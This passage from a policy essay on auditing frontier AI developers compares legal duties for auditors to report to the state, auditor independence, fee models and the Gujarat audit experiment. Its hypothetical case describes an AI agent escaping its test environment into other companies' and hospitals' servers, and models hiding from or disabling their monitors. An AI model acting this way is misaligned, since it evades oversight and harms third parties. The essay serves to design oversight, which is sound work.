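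Stein and colleagues describe how governments divide the work, and acknowledge that they did not measure which regimes are most effective. Heavy public involvement does not guarantee a good result. America's aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. But private firms can hardly do some checks at all. For example, testing whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge. A public body also does not need to be invited back, which removes the pressure that METR described.

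The draft duty can accommodate a public body that does only part of the work. Private auditors would do the yearly searches and most unannounced tests. The public body would test the most dangerous capabilities, and it could take over an investigation when a lead pointed to one of those capabilities or when the developer obstructed the auditor. It would need some expert staff anyway to check the private auditors' work.

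The private auditor and the public body may each leave a task to the other. If the law reserved a test for a public body that had lost half its budget, the test might not be done, and the auditor could truthfully say that it was not responsible. The auditor should therefore remain responsible for each task until the public body accepts that task in writing. If the auditor lacks the security clearance or expertise to do a task, it should state in its report that nobody has done it.

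## A duty to report to the state

Once Calder has opened tickets 42 and 43, it needs to know whether and when it must tell the government what they contain. Some financial auditors already have such a duty. American auditors must give the company several chances to deal with a problem before reporting it to the regulator, while South African auditors report to the regulator first.

### Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act

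Congress added section 10A in 1995. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a listed company's auditor that becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred" must determine whether the act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must also tell management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.

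The auditor has to go further only if it concludes that the act materially affects the accounts, that management and the board have not taken "timely and appropriate remedial actions", and that this failure is likely to make it resign or depart from its standard report. It must then report these conclusions to the board, which has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

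An auditor can resign at this point, but it must still send the report by the same deadline. By contrast, Calder's contract in the opening case still binds it to confidentiality after it resigns. Section 10A also bars private lawsuits against the auditor over the contents of its report to the SEC. An auditor that wilfully fails to send the report risks a civil penalty.

*Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the SEC received only 29 such reports between the start of 1996 and 15 May 2003, about four a year. The accountants' professional body told GAO that boards usually deal with illegal acts once they hear about them. If that is right, the threat of a report to the SEC is usually enough to make boards act.

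But the SEC had also brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it received. Auditors settled six of these cases, agreeing in five to suspensions of one to ten years. The SEC looked for missing reports partly by reading the notices that companies must file when an auditor leaves. It received about 2,800 of these notices in fiscal year 2002. Probably some boards fixed their problems and some auditors kept quiet. The figures are old, and they don't count silent auditors the SEC missed.

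### South Africa's reportable irregularities

Under section 45 of South Africa's *Auditing Profession Act, 2005*, an auditor that "is satisfied or has reason to believe" that a reportable irregularity has taken place must send a written report to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) "without delay". It must then tell the company's directors within three days. Within 30 days of the first report, it must discuss the matter with the directors, hear their side and send IRBA a second report stating whether the irregularity is continuing, has stopped or never existed. IRBA passes the continuing cases to the responsible authority, such as the tax service.

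The Act defines a reportable irregularity as an unlawful act or omission by someone responsible for managing the entity. The act or omission must also meet one of three conditions: it is likely to cause material financial loss to the entity or its investors or creditors, it amounts to fraud or theft, or it materially breaches a fiduciary duty. Unlike section 10A, the definition doesn't depend on whether the accounts are wrong. It would fit AI badly in one respect, because an AI agent's escape is not an act by a manager, although a manager's decision to hide the escape might qualify.

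An auditor that fails to report commits a criminal offence. Since 2021, the section, headed *Duty to report on irregularities*, has also barred the client from removing the auditor before the second report.

South African auditors use the procedure often. IRBA (2025) counted 109 first reports between January and March 2025, a pace of about 440 a year. In the 108 second reports that followed, auditors said the irregularity was continuing in 75 cases, had stopped in 27 and had never existed in six. The most common breaches concerned company law, income tax, pension funds and unemployment insurance. Many of these would never have reached the SEC under section 10A, so the two countries' totals are not a fair comparison of how willing their auditors are to report.

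Maroun and Wainer (2013) argue in *To Report or Not to Report* that a duty to report to the state improves confidence in audits only if the laws behind it are consistent. They point out that South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 introduced a different definition of a reportable irregularity. AI auditors could face the same difficulty, because Illinois and the FRONTIER bill define a critical safety incident differently.

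### Article 12 in the European Union

The European rule grew out of the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991 after a huge fraud. British law at the time allowed a bank's auditor to report suspicions to the Bank of England but did not require it. An official inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham recommended making such reports a duty, and in 1995 the EU required member states to impose a duty to report on auditors of financial firms.

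Article 12 of Regulation 537/2014 now applies the duty to auditors of all "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The auditor must promptly tell the client's supervisor about anything it learns during the audit that may lead to a material breach of the laws governing the client's business, a material threat to the client's continued functioning, or a qualified, adverse or refused audit opinion. A member state can have these reports sent to the audit regulator instead. An auditor that reports in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure.

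The duty to report threats to a bank's continued functioning is the most useful precedent for AI, because it covers dangers as well as offences. A bank may obey every rule and still be about to run out of money, and its supervisor needs to know. Similarly, an AI developer may follow its own framework while its safeguards are failing.

Article 7 of the same Regulation, which covers suspected fraud and other irregularities, works more like section 10A. The auditor asks the company to investigate, and reports the matter to the authorities only if the company does not.

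| Rule | Trigger | Certainty required | When the client learns | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | Illegal act that materially affects the accounts and that the company has not remedied | A conclusion that all the conditions apply | Before the state | One business day after the company fails to notify | SEC | No private lawsuits over the report |
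| South Africa, section 45 | Serious unlawful act by management | Reason to believe | Up to three days after the state | Without delay | Audit regulator, which informs others | Client cannot remove the auditor before the second report |
| EU, Article 12 | Material breach, threat to the client's functioning, or unfavourable opinion | Information that "may" lead to one of these | No rule | Promptly | Usually the client's supervisor | Good-faith reports breach no duty of confidentiality |
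| FRONTIER bill, emergency referral | Imminent catastrophic risk | The IVO's own determination | No rule | 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce | Developer's confidentiality rules must be narrow |

### Northgate under each rule

Suppose an AI law copied each of these rules in turn, applying it to safety instead of accounts, and also required Northgate to follow its own framework. Under the framework, staff must review every serious incident in writing before a release.

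On Monday 1 March Calder notices the missing ticket numbers. On Tuesday it opens the tickets, which describe an agent that left its test environment and entered another company's servers. They also show that a vice-president cancelled the review. By Monday 8 March Calder has confirmed all this from the network records.

Under a copy of section 10A, Calder tells management and the board committee on 8 March. The board promises to look into it, and Calder has to give it some time because the law requires a timely response but doesn't define "timely". By Monday 12 April nothing has changed, so Calder reports formally to the board. Northgate must notify the state by Tuesday. If it doesn't, Calder must do so by Wednesday 14 April, more than six weeks after Calder saw the gap in the numbers. If the board had repaired the test environment and carried out the review in March, this rule would not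 have required anyone to tell the state.

Under the South African rule, the tickets alone would give Calder reason to believe there had been a serious breach, and it could report on Tuesday 2 March. It would have to tell Northgate's directors by Friday 5 March and send its second report by Thursday 1 April. The state would hear of the suspected breach six weeks earlier than under section 10A, but Northgate would also hear of it before Calder had finished checking the network records, and somebody might delete them. The regulator would need to order Northgate, before Friday, to preserve its records.

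Under Article 12, the deadline would be similar, perhaps 3 or 4 March, depending on how a court interpreted "promptly". Calder would not have to send a second report or tell Northgate.

If Northgate is large enough for the heavier audit under the FRONTIER bill, Calder's deadline for reporting depends on what the agent is doing now. If Calder determines at 3 p.m. on 8 March that copies of the agent are still running and are breaking into hospital systems in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has until 3 p.m. on Thursday 11 March to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. If Northgate shut the agent down weeks ago, Calder probably has nothing to refer. But if Calder concluded on 8 March that an earlier favourable finding about Northgate's containment no longer held, it would have until 15 March to inform the government. If there was no earlier favourable finding, Calder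 could wait for its next regular report, which would be due by 15 July if it sent the last one on 15 January.

An auditor's duty matters most when the developer has failed to report the escape itself, as the bill would require.

### Dangers that are not yet imminent

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* gives the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is ambiguous. The bill already defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so a weakness that could kill people in three years is arguably a "present" risk today. But an auditor that wants to keep its client will prefer the everyday meaning of "imminent", and can point out that the referral exists to let the Secretary consider an emergency order.

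On that everyday meaning, the referral leaves out some very serious findings. For example, Calder's tests might show that each new Northgate model hides more from its monitors than the last, while a much larger model is five months from finishing training. Or Calder might learn that Northgate has disbanded the team that tests for biological dangers, just before it trains a model that could be much better at biology. Neither finding means that anyone will die this week. But a regulator could do more about either one now than after the new model is in use, because Northgate can still change the training run or hire the team back.

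The bill's six-monthly reports should cover most of these slower dangers, although a finding made at a random time would be reported three months later on average. If a state copied only the 72-hour referral, its officials might never learn of the slower dangers. A better law would require emergencies to be reported within a few days, and any other finding that would materially change a regulator's view of catastrophic risk within a couple of weeks.

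### Would developers hide more?

Companies have long objected that they will tell an auditor less if the auditor may pass it on, as Amerada Hess argued about its tax papers. AI auditors could lose a lot of information this way, because they learn much of it from conversation. Northgate's engineer might never have mentioned "the time the agent got out" to an auditor who had to report it. OpenAI also did not have to let METR in to interview its researchers.

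Finance offers only indirect evidence on whether a duty to report makes clients hide problems from auditors, because nobody can count what clients hid. After nearly twenty years under such a duty, South African auditors still file more than 100 reports of irregularities a quarter, which suggests they can still learn some things from clients. This is weak evidence, since a breach of tax law often shows up in a company's records whatever its managers say.

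Lamoreaux found that auditors open to American inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls. This is also somewhat reassuring, because they would probably have reported fewer if clients had responded by shutting them out. But the inspectors were mainly checking the auditors, so clients had less to fear from them than from a direct report to the state.

The duty may be worth having even if it makes developers less candid. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an auditor with no duty to report learns of 80 out of 100 serious problems, and that developers fix 60% of those, or 48. If the duty raised that rate to 90%, the public would be better off as long as the auditor still learned of at least 54 problems. Developers would have to hide about a third of what they now reveal to cancel the benefit.

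The law can also make it harder to hide information from auditors. In Britain, a company's auditor can demand information from any employee, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. An AI law could include the same rules and also let the auditor collect logs directly from the developer's systems, so that it relied less on what people chose to say. Northgate might respond by having lawyers run its incident reviews and claiming legal privilege over them. Calder could still read the network records, because American privilege covers what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts.

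A narrow trigger for reporting would protect much of the candour auditors need. Engineers could talk freely about ordinary bugs, failed experiments and disagreements over method if they knew the auditor had to report only serious dangers and deliberate concealment. The law should also bar employers from sacking engineers for speaking to the auditor.

The objection is much stronger for voluntary audits. A developer that can turn auditors away will probably prefer an auditor with no duty to report. If lawmakers imposed the duty only on auditors that developers invite in, the main effect might be fewer invitations. Lawmakers should impose the duty together with compulsory audits and rights of access.

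### Too many reports

If the law punishes an auditor for staying silent but not for reporting needlessly, a cautious auditor will report everything. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) called this "crying wolf" in a model of money-laundering law. When banks face heavy fines for failing to report suspicious transactions, they may file so many reports that the authorities can't pick out the important ones. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

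Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen large developers, so a regulator is unlikely to receive too many reports to handle. It might still receive many vague ones, filed mainly to protect the auditor. South Africa's second report helps with this because the auditor must take a definite position within 30 days. Auditors withdrew the original suspicion in only six of the 108 second reports in early 2025, which suggests that a trigger as low as "reason to believe" need not cause many false alarms. However, auditors may be reluctant to admit that they were wrong, so the true number of false alarms could be higher.

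### A regulator that does not act

Regulators may not act promptly on an auditor's warning. According to a later US Senate inquiry, the accounting firm Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England in April 1990 that some of BCCI's transactions were false or deceitful. The Bank of England and other regulators did not shut BCCI down until July 1991.

The SEC did better with its 29 reports. Officials told GAO that they had investigated every one. By May 2003 the SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. It sometimes closed a case because the company had fixed the problem to its satisfaction or had gone out of business. But the SEC was already handling about 600 enforcement cases a year, while an AI regulator would have to build its staff from almost nothing. It would need people who could read Calder's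 report on the day it arrived and tell whether the agent was still dangerous.

The regulator also needs suitable powers. Under the FRONTIER bill, after a model is provisionally suspended, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a final order lasting up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the developer can seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and risks penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day if it disobeys. These powers are strong, but they don't cover slower dangers. If Calder warned that the next model would probably deceive its monitors, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but the Secretary could not use an emergency order to stop the training run unless the risk was imminent.

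A legislature could at least make inaction visible by requiring the regulator to acknowledge each report within two working days, record its decision and reasons, and tell legislators every year how many reports it received and how it responded. Auditors of English councils can also publish a public interest report if an authority does not act. An AI auditor could seldom do this safely while attackers could still exploit the weakness it had found.

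### Protection for the auditor, and a draft duty

Calder's contract forbids it from telling the state anything, so the law must explicitly override the contract. Article 12 does this most cleanly. Section 10A blocks private lawsuits over the auditor's report, but only for reports made at the last step of its procedure. US federal law already protects individuals from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This might help Calder's analyst, but it would be less help to Calder itself, because Northgate could sue the company for breach of contract. It would also be less help to anyone who reported a danger that broke no law.

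A duty to report could read as follows:

> An auditor must inform the regulator if it has reasonable grounds to believe that:
>
> (a) a model poses a catastrophic risk that the developer's safeguards do not adequately control;
>
> (b) the developer has concealed a serious incident from the auditor or the state; or
>
> (c) the developer has obstructed the audit.
>
> The auditor must report within 14 days, or within 72 hours if serious harm may be imminent, even if the developer objects or has fixed the problem. It must send a second report within 30 days of the first. An auditor that reports in good faith does not breach any contract or duty of confidentiality.

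The deadlines run from when the auditor has reasonable grounds, so the auditor can't postpone its report by putting off a formal determination, as it could under the FRONTIER bill. Fourteen days gives Calder time to show Northgate its evidence and correct mistakes, which is the main advantage of section 10A, but Northgate's board can't delay the report indefinitely. Calder could also report without warning Northgate if it feared somebody would destroy the records.

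Paragraph (a) covers dangers that develop slowly and dangers that break no law. Paragraph (b) would apply to Northgate even though its agent hurt nobody, and paragraph (c) reduces a developer's incentive to refuse access. The word "adequately" requires the auditor to make a difficult judgement, so the regulator should publish examples, such as a safeguard that fails most of the time or a model that repeatedly disables its own monitoring.

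Northgate could still hire a different auditor next year. South Africa's ban on removing an auditor ends once the auditor has sent its second report, which Calder could do as early as 1 April.

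## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Northgate can hire another auditor when its contract with Calder ends, without giving a reason. A law can require Calder to search for hidden problems and report them to the state, but Calder may lose its client for doing both well.

### When concealment pays

Suppose Calder has found something that Northgate would rather keep quiet. If Calder cared only about money, it would conceal the finding whenever

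q × V > p × L

V is the value to Calder of Northgate's future business, and q is how much reporting the finding raises the chance of losing that business. If Northgate would drop Calder 10% of the time after a clean report and 60% of the time after a bad one, q is 0.5. p is the chance that Calder is caught concealing the finding, and L is what Calder would then lose through fines, a revoked licence or the departure of other clients.

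DeAngelo (1981) explained in *Auditor size and audit quality* why future income matters so much. An auditor that already knows a client can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can expect a profit for as long as it keeps the client. The client can take those profits away by switching auditors, which gives it bargaining power. V therefore counts future profits rather than fees.

Suppose Northgate pays Calder $5 million a year for audits that cost Calder $3 million a year to perform, and Calder expects to keep the work for ten years. V is then $20 million, ignoring interest. If q is 0.5, p is 0.05 and L is $50 million, the expected cost to Calder is $10 million (qV) if it reports and $2.5 million (pL) if it conceals, so Calder is financially better off concealing.

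A regulator could reverse this by raising p to 0.25, because concealment would then cost an expected $12.5 million. Taking the choice of auditor away from Northgate would also reverse it. If that brought q down to zero, Calder would lose nothing by reporting. Larger penalties are less promising because, with p still at 0.05, L would have to exceed $200 million, and Calder can't lose more than it owns.

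A legal duty to report works mostly through L, because it makes concealment an offence or a ground for losing a licence. It can also lower q a little, because Northgate gains less by dismissing Calder if every possible replacement has the same duty. Northgate still gains if the next auditor is less likely to find the problem.

DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones, because a large firm caught protecting one client could lose its profits from all the others. This deterrent works only if the other clients want a strict auditor, which AI developers might not, or if a licensing body forces them to leave a lax one.

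The formula leaves out conscience. Many people who evaluate AI models took the job because they worry about the dangers, and some would give up $10 million rather than hide one. The formula also leaves out most of the effects of reputation. A nonprofit known for honesty, for example, attracts donors and staff more easily.

The formula also understates the problem because it assumes that Calder knows it is concealing something. An auditor might instead choose a milder adjective, or decide that tickets 42 and 43 are outside its scope. Nobody could easily prove afterwards what it had known, so p would be very low.

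V can also include things other than money. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, yet it admitted that concern about future invitations had affected some of its drafting. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure across the field. They add that compulsory audits, standard contract terms and regulatory oversight partly offset it in other kinds of auditing.

### Fees that depend on the result

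The main fee rule in the 2026 laws bans paying auditors according to what they find. EU financial auditors work under a similar ban. The EU definition, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, covers fees calculated on a predetermined basis from the outcome of a transaction or the result of the work. It does not cover a client's decision about whom to hire next year.

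If Northgate promised Calder a bonus, B, for a clean report, Calder would gain from concealment whenever B + q × V was greater than p × L. With a bonus of $1 million, Calder would compare $11 million with $2.5 million. Banning the bonus would only reduce the $11 million to $10 million, because Northgate could still reward Calder by hiring it again.

The ban is still worth having, since it imposes almost no burden and stops the crudest deals. If the law lets developers choose their auditors, it could do more by requiring them to appoint an auditor for a fixed term, say five years, and to get the regulator's consent before dismissing it early. Calder could then report fairly freely in the first years, but q would rise again near the end of the term unless the law also prohibited renewal.

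### Limits on dependence

Lawmakers can also limit how much an auditor depends on any one client. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) does this for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. An auditor that gets more than 15% of its total income from one such client for three years running must tell the client's audit committee, according to legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities*. The committee then considers whether this threatens the auditor's independence and whether there are enough safeguards, but the engagement does not end automatically.

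A strict 15% cap on the share of an auditor's income from any one client would be hard to meet in AI, where there are perhaps a dozen large developers. If all its clients pay the same amount and it has no other income, an auditor needs at least seven, because each of six clients would provide 16.7% of its income and each of seven would provide 14.3%. A 10% cap would require ten. An auditor with fewer clients would need other income. For example, under the 15% cap, an auditor with six clients that each pay $5 million a year would need about $3.3 million a year from other sources.

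| Developers audited | Share of audit income from each | Other income needed for a 15% cap | Other income needed for a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $23.3 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 25% | $13.3 million | $30 million |
| 7 | 14.3% | None | $15 million |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

If four clients each paid Calder $5 million, it would earn $20 million from audits. To keep each fee to no more than 15% of its income, Calder would need a total income of at least $33.3 million, including $13.3 million from elsewhere. If a fifth client paid $10 million, Calder would need a total income of at least $66.7 million.

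The cap also makes it harder to have several auditors. If twelve developers each hired one auditor and split evenly between two firms, both firms would break a 15% cap unless they had other income. A single firm auditing all twelve would comply easily, but developers and the public would then depend on that one firm.

The $13.3 million might bring new conflicts. Calder can't solve the problem by selling consultancy to the same four developers, because each would still supply a quarter of its income. If one foundation gave the whole sum, it would provide 40% of Calder's income, more than any developer. The foundation might own shares in Northgate, or it might prefer to fund auditors that report alarming results. A government department that relies on Northgate's models might have a conflict as a customer too, since it may not want to learn that they are unsafe.

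Banks and hospitals that use AI have better reasons to want accurate findings, as does a company that hires Calder to test its ordinary computer security and has no stake in frontier AI. But working for these clients would take scarce experts away from frontier models. It would also favour large accounting and testing firms, which could easily meet the cap, over the specialists who know most about the dangers. A sensible cap would count all income from a developer and its main investors, and the auditor should have to publicly disclose any other source that supplies more than 15% of its income.

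Auditors aren't guaranteed to be independent even when each client provides only a very small share of their revenue. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved badly misleading accounts. The partners in charge of the audit depended on Enron's fees far more than the firm did. A cap on the share of revenue an AI auditor can get from one client should therefore apply to individual offices and lead auditors as well as the whole firm.

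EU law separately limits what an auditor can earn from selling other services to an audit client. If an auditor sells such services for three or more years in a row, the fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee from that client over the last three years. PANA's *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026), a guide from Poland's audit regulator, presents this limit and the Regulation's list of prohibited services as parts of one system for protecting independence. Under an equivalent 70% rule, Calder could sell Northgate another $3.5 million of services a year. If these were as profitable as the audit, V would rise from $20 million to $34 million.

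### The Gujarat experiment

Caps and fee bans still let the client choose its auditor. The best evidence on taking that power away comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the factory's emissions and sent its report to both the factory and the regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports.

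Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and mostly gave them only a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. Each factory in the reformed system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.

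Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, in unannounced visits called "back-checks". Half of these visits came within ten days of the audit. The colleges never audited this class of factory themselves, so they weren't checking their rivals. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

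#### Effects on auditors and factories

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that would satisfy the law without attracting attention.

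Across all the pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%, but some cheating continued. Under the reforms, auditors still put 39% of their particle readings in the narrow band, while only 14% of back-checks fell in it.

Factories in the reformed system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the ordinary system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, puts the fall at 28%. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The size of the overall fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system. When Duflo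 and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The dirtiest factories cleaned up most, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator gave closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. Honest audits thus seem to have changed a factory's behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

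#### A package of changes

In the inequality, random assignment lowered q and back-checks raised p. Better pay may have raised L, because auditors had more income to lose if the regulator struck them off. But Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, and their sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show whether back-checks or assignment would have worked alone.

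Several audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at factories in the reformed one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the reformed system, or from auditors becoming more honest once they had more money. A firm's scruples were presumably the same in both systems, so they don't explain the difference in its reports.

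The evidence is weaker for two parts of the package, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. However, all the auditors there became eligible at once, so this was not a randomised test. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate at other factories after a back-check on one of their clients.

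Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If nobody checked the work, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. Assigning auditors would also do little good if the fee was too low to cover an honest audit. These arguments are convincing, but the experiment did not test them.

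The reforms cost an estimated $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012, and its revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither factories nor regulators can choose them, and factories pay a fixed fee.

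India's national government published rules for certifying private environmental auditors on 29 August 2025, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules also provide for auditors to be assigned at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. At the end of December, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency for the scheme, so it is too early to judge the results.

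### Back-checks on AI auditors

Back-checks would be harder in AI because many audit findings aren't numbers. Two competent teams can measure emissions from the same chimney and get similar readings, but they might honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. A regulator should therefore concentrate its back-checks on work that a second team can repeat, such as a test of how often a model helps with a prohibited task, or a search of specified logs for unauthorised access.

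AI audits are in one respect easier to back-check than audits of factory emissions, because emissions vary from day to day, while a developer can keep the exact model and logs that the auditor examined. The law should require developers to keep both until the time for a back-check has passed.

With a dozen developers, checking one whole audit in five would mean two or three checks a year, and some auditors would go years without one. Gujarat's regulator avoided this problem by sampling readings instead of whole audits. An AI regulator could repeat a random fifth of the work in every audit and keep the selection secret until the auditor had filed its report. This might cost about $1 million for a $5 million audit. A government testing institute or a university laboratory could do the work if it did not also compete for audits.

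Suppose the back-check has a one in five chance of covering Calder's ticketing system. If a second team that looked there would certainly expose the concealment, and the old 5% chance of discovery still applied otherwise, p would be 24%. Concealment would then cost Calder an expected $12 million, slightly more than the $10 million it would lose by reporting. But if the second team would notice the jump from 41 to 44 only half the time, p would be 14.5% and the expected cost would be $7.25 million, so Calder would again lose less by concealing. Back-checks of this quality would have to be combined with a lower q to deter concealment.

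Bonuses for accuracy are riskier in AI audits. If Calder earned more by agreeing with the second team, it might leave out an unusual finding that the second team was unlikely to reproduce, even though that finding could be the most important one. A regulator could pay bonuses for repeatable measurements but should not pay them for open-ended investigations.

### Other ways to pay

Philanthropies and developers currently pay for AI assessments. Raji and colleagues found that, in the American audit systems they compared, whether the audited party pays generally depends on whether the auditor is public, like nursing home inspectors, or private, like the firms that test children's toys. Private AI auditors don't have to follow that pattern. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including insurers, customers, pools run by regulators and industry levies. They say payment by insurers or regulators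 deserves particular attention, but they recommend no model yet because there is so little evidence.

#### A pooled levy with assignment

A regulator could charge every large developer a fee, pool the money, and use it to pay auditors that the regulator assigns. If each of twelve developers paid $6 million a year, the $72 million pool would cover twelve $5 million audits and leave $12 million for the back-checks. England already sets the fees for council audits centrally.

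This is close to the arrangement in the Gujarat experiment, except that the researchers there raised the money for the central pool instead of collecting it from the factories. It probably makes little difference whether developers pay, as long as they can't withhold the money or choose who gets it.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors and they have different skills. The regulator could randomly choose a lead auditor from those qualified and let it hire specialists in biology or computer security. Developers should be able to object to an auditor because it has a conflict of interest, but not because it has a reputation for toughness. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when an auditor needs time to learn about its client, as an AI auditor would.

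A flat fee could weaken the duty to investigate. If Calder receives $5 million whatever it does, each day it spends on tickets 42 and 43 reduces its profit. The pool therefore needs a reserve so the regulator can pay for extra work when an auditor finds a serious lead. The regulator should decide requests for this money within a day or two, and Northgate should have no say.

Assignment also gives the regulator power over the auditor. A government that wanted its AI industry to look safe could stop using auditors that found problems, which would bring q back in another form. A public random draw would make this harder, as would requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for removing an auditor from the list. In the United States, an auditor assigned by the state would also look more like a government agent, so the constitutional safeguards on government searches would more clearly apply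 to its searches.

#### Insurers and customers

An insurer that would have to pay for an AI accident has good reason to want the truth about the risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals" for auditors. If Northgate's insurer hired Calder, an unfavorable report on Northgate might even save the insurer money.

However, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose it has promised to pay up to $200 million and a disaster would cost $10 billion. An audit that reduced the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million a year to society but only $200,000 to the insurer, which would not pay $5 million for it. Northgate also chooses its insurer, so it could avoid one that always sent demanding auditors. And an insurer that receives worrying findings may raise the premium or cancel the policy without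 telling the state, so the auditor would still need a legal duty to report them.

Customers who rely on AI models could also pay for audits. Credit ratings provide some evidence for this, since some agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the rated companies seemed to have more business at stake, much as the formula's V would predict. But customers mainly want to know whether a product is safe for them to use. A bank has little reason to pay for an investigation of a model that Northgate uses only internally, and every customer would prefer that another paid.

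#### Public funds

The state could pay private auditors out of general taxation. This removes the developer's power over fees, and $72 million a year is a small sum for a national government. But taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for checks on some of the world's richest companies, and a legislature could cut the budget after an unwelcome report. A levy is less vulnerable to such cuts if the law sets it in advance and reserves the money for audits.

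Whoever pays, the auditor also needs a legal right of access, because otherwise the developer can still decide whether to let it back in.

A pooled levy with random assignment and back-checks seems the best option for compulsory audits. It wouldn't quite reduce q to zero, because Northgate could still choose whom to invite for voluntary tests before a release or hire as a consultant, and Calder might want that work.

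## Competition between auditors

If a regulator assigns auditors at random, an auditor can't win more work by inventing a better way to find hidden dangers. Most current laws and bills let developers choose their auditors. Some supporters of independent verification see this as a strength, because auditors would have to improve to attract clients.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this argument in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, government would decide what outcomes it wants, license several private regulators, and require each AI company to hire one. The regulators would choose their own methods, and companies could switch regulators to get a cheaper or more efficient service. Regulators would not compete on how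 well they protect the public, because any that missed the government's targets would risk losing their licence.

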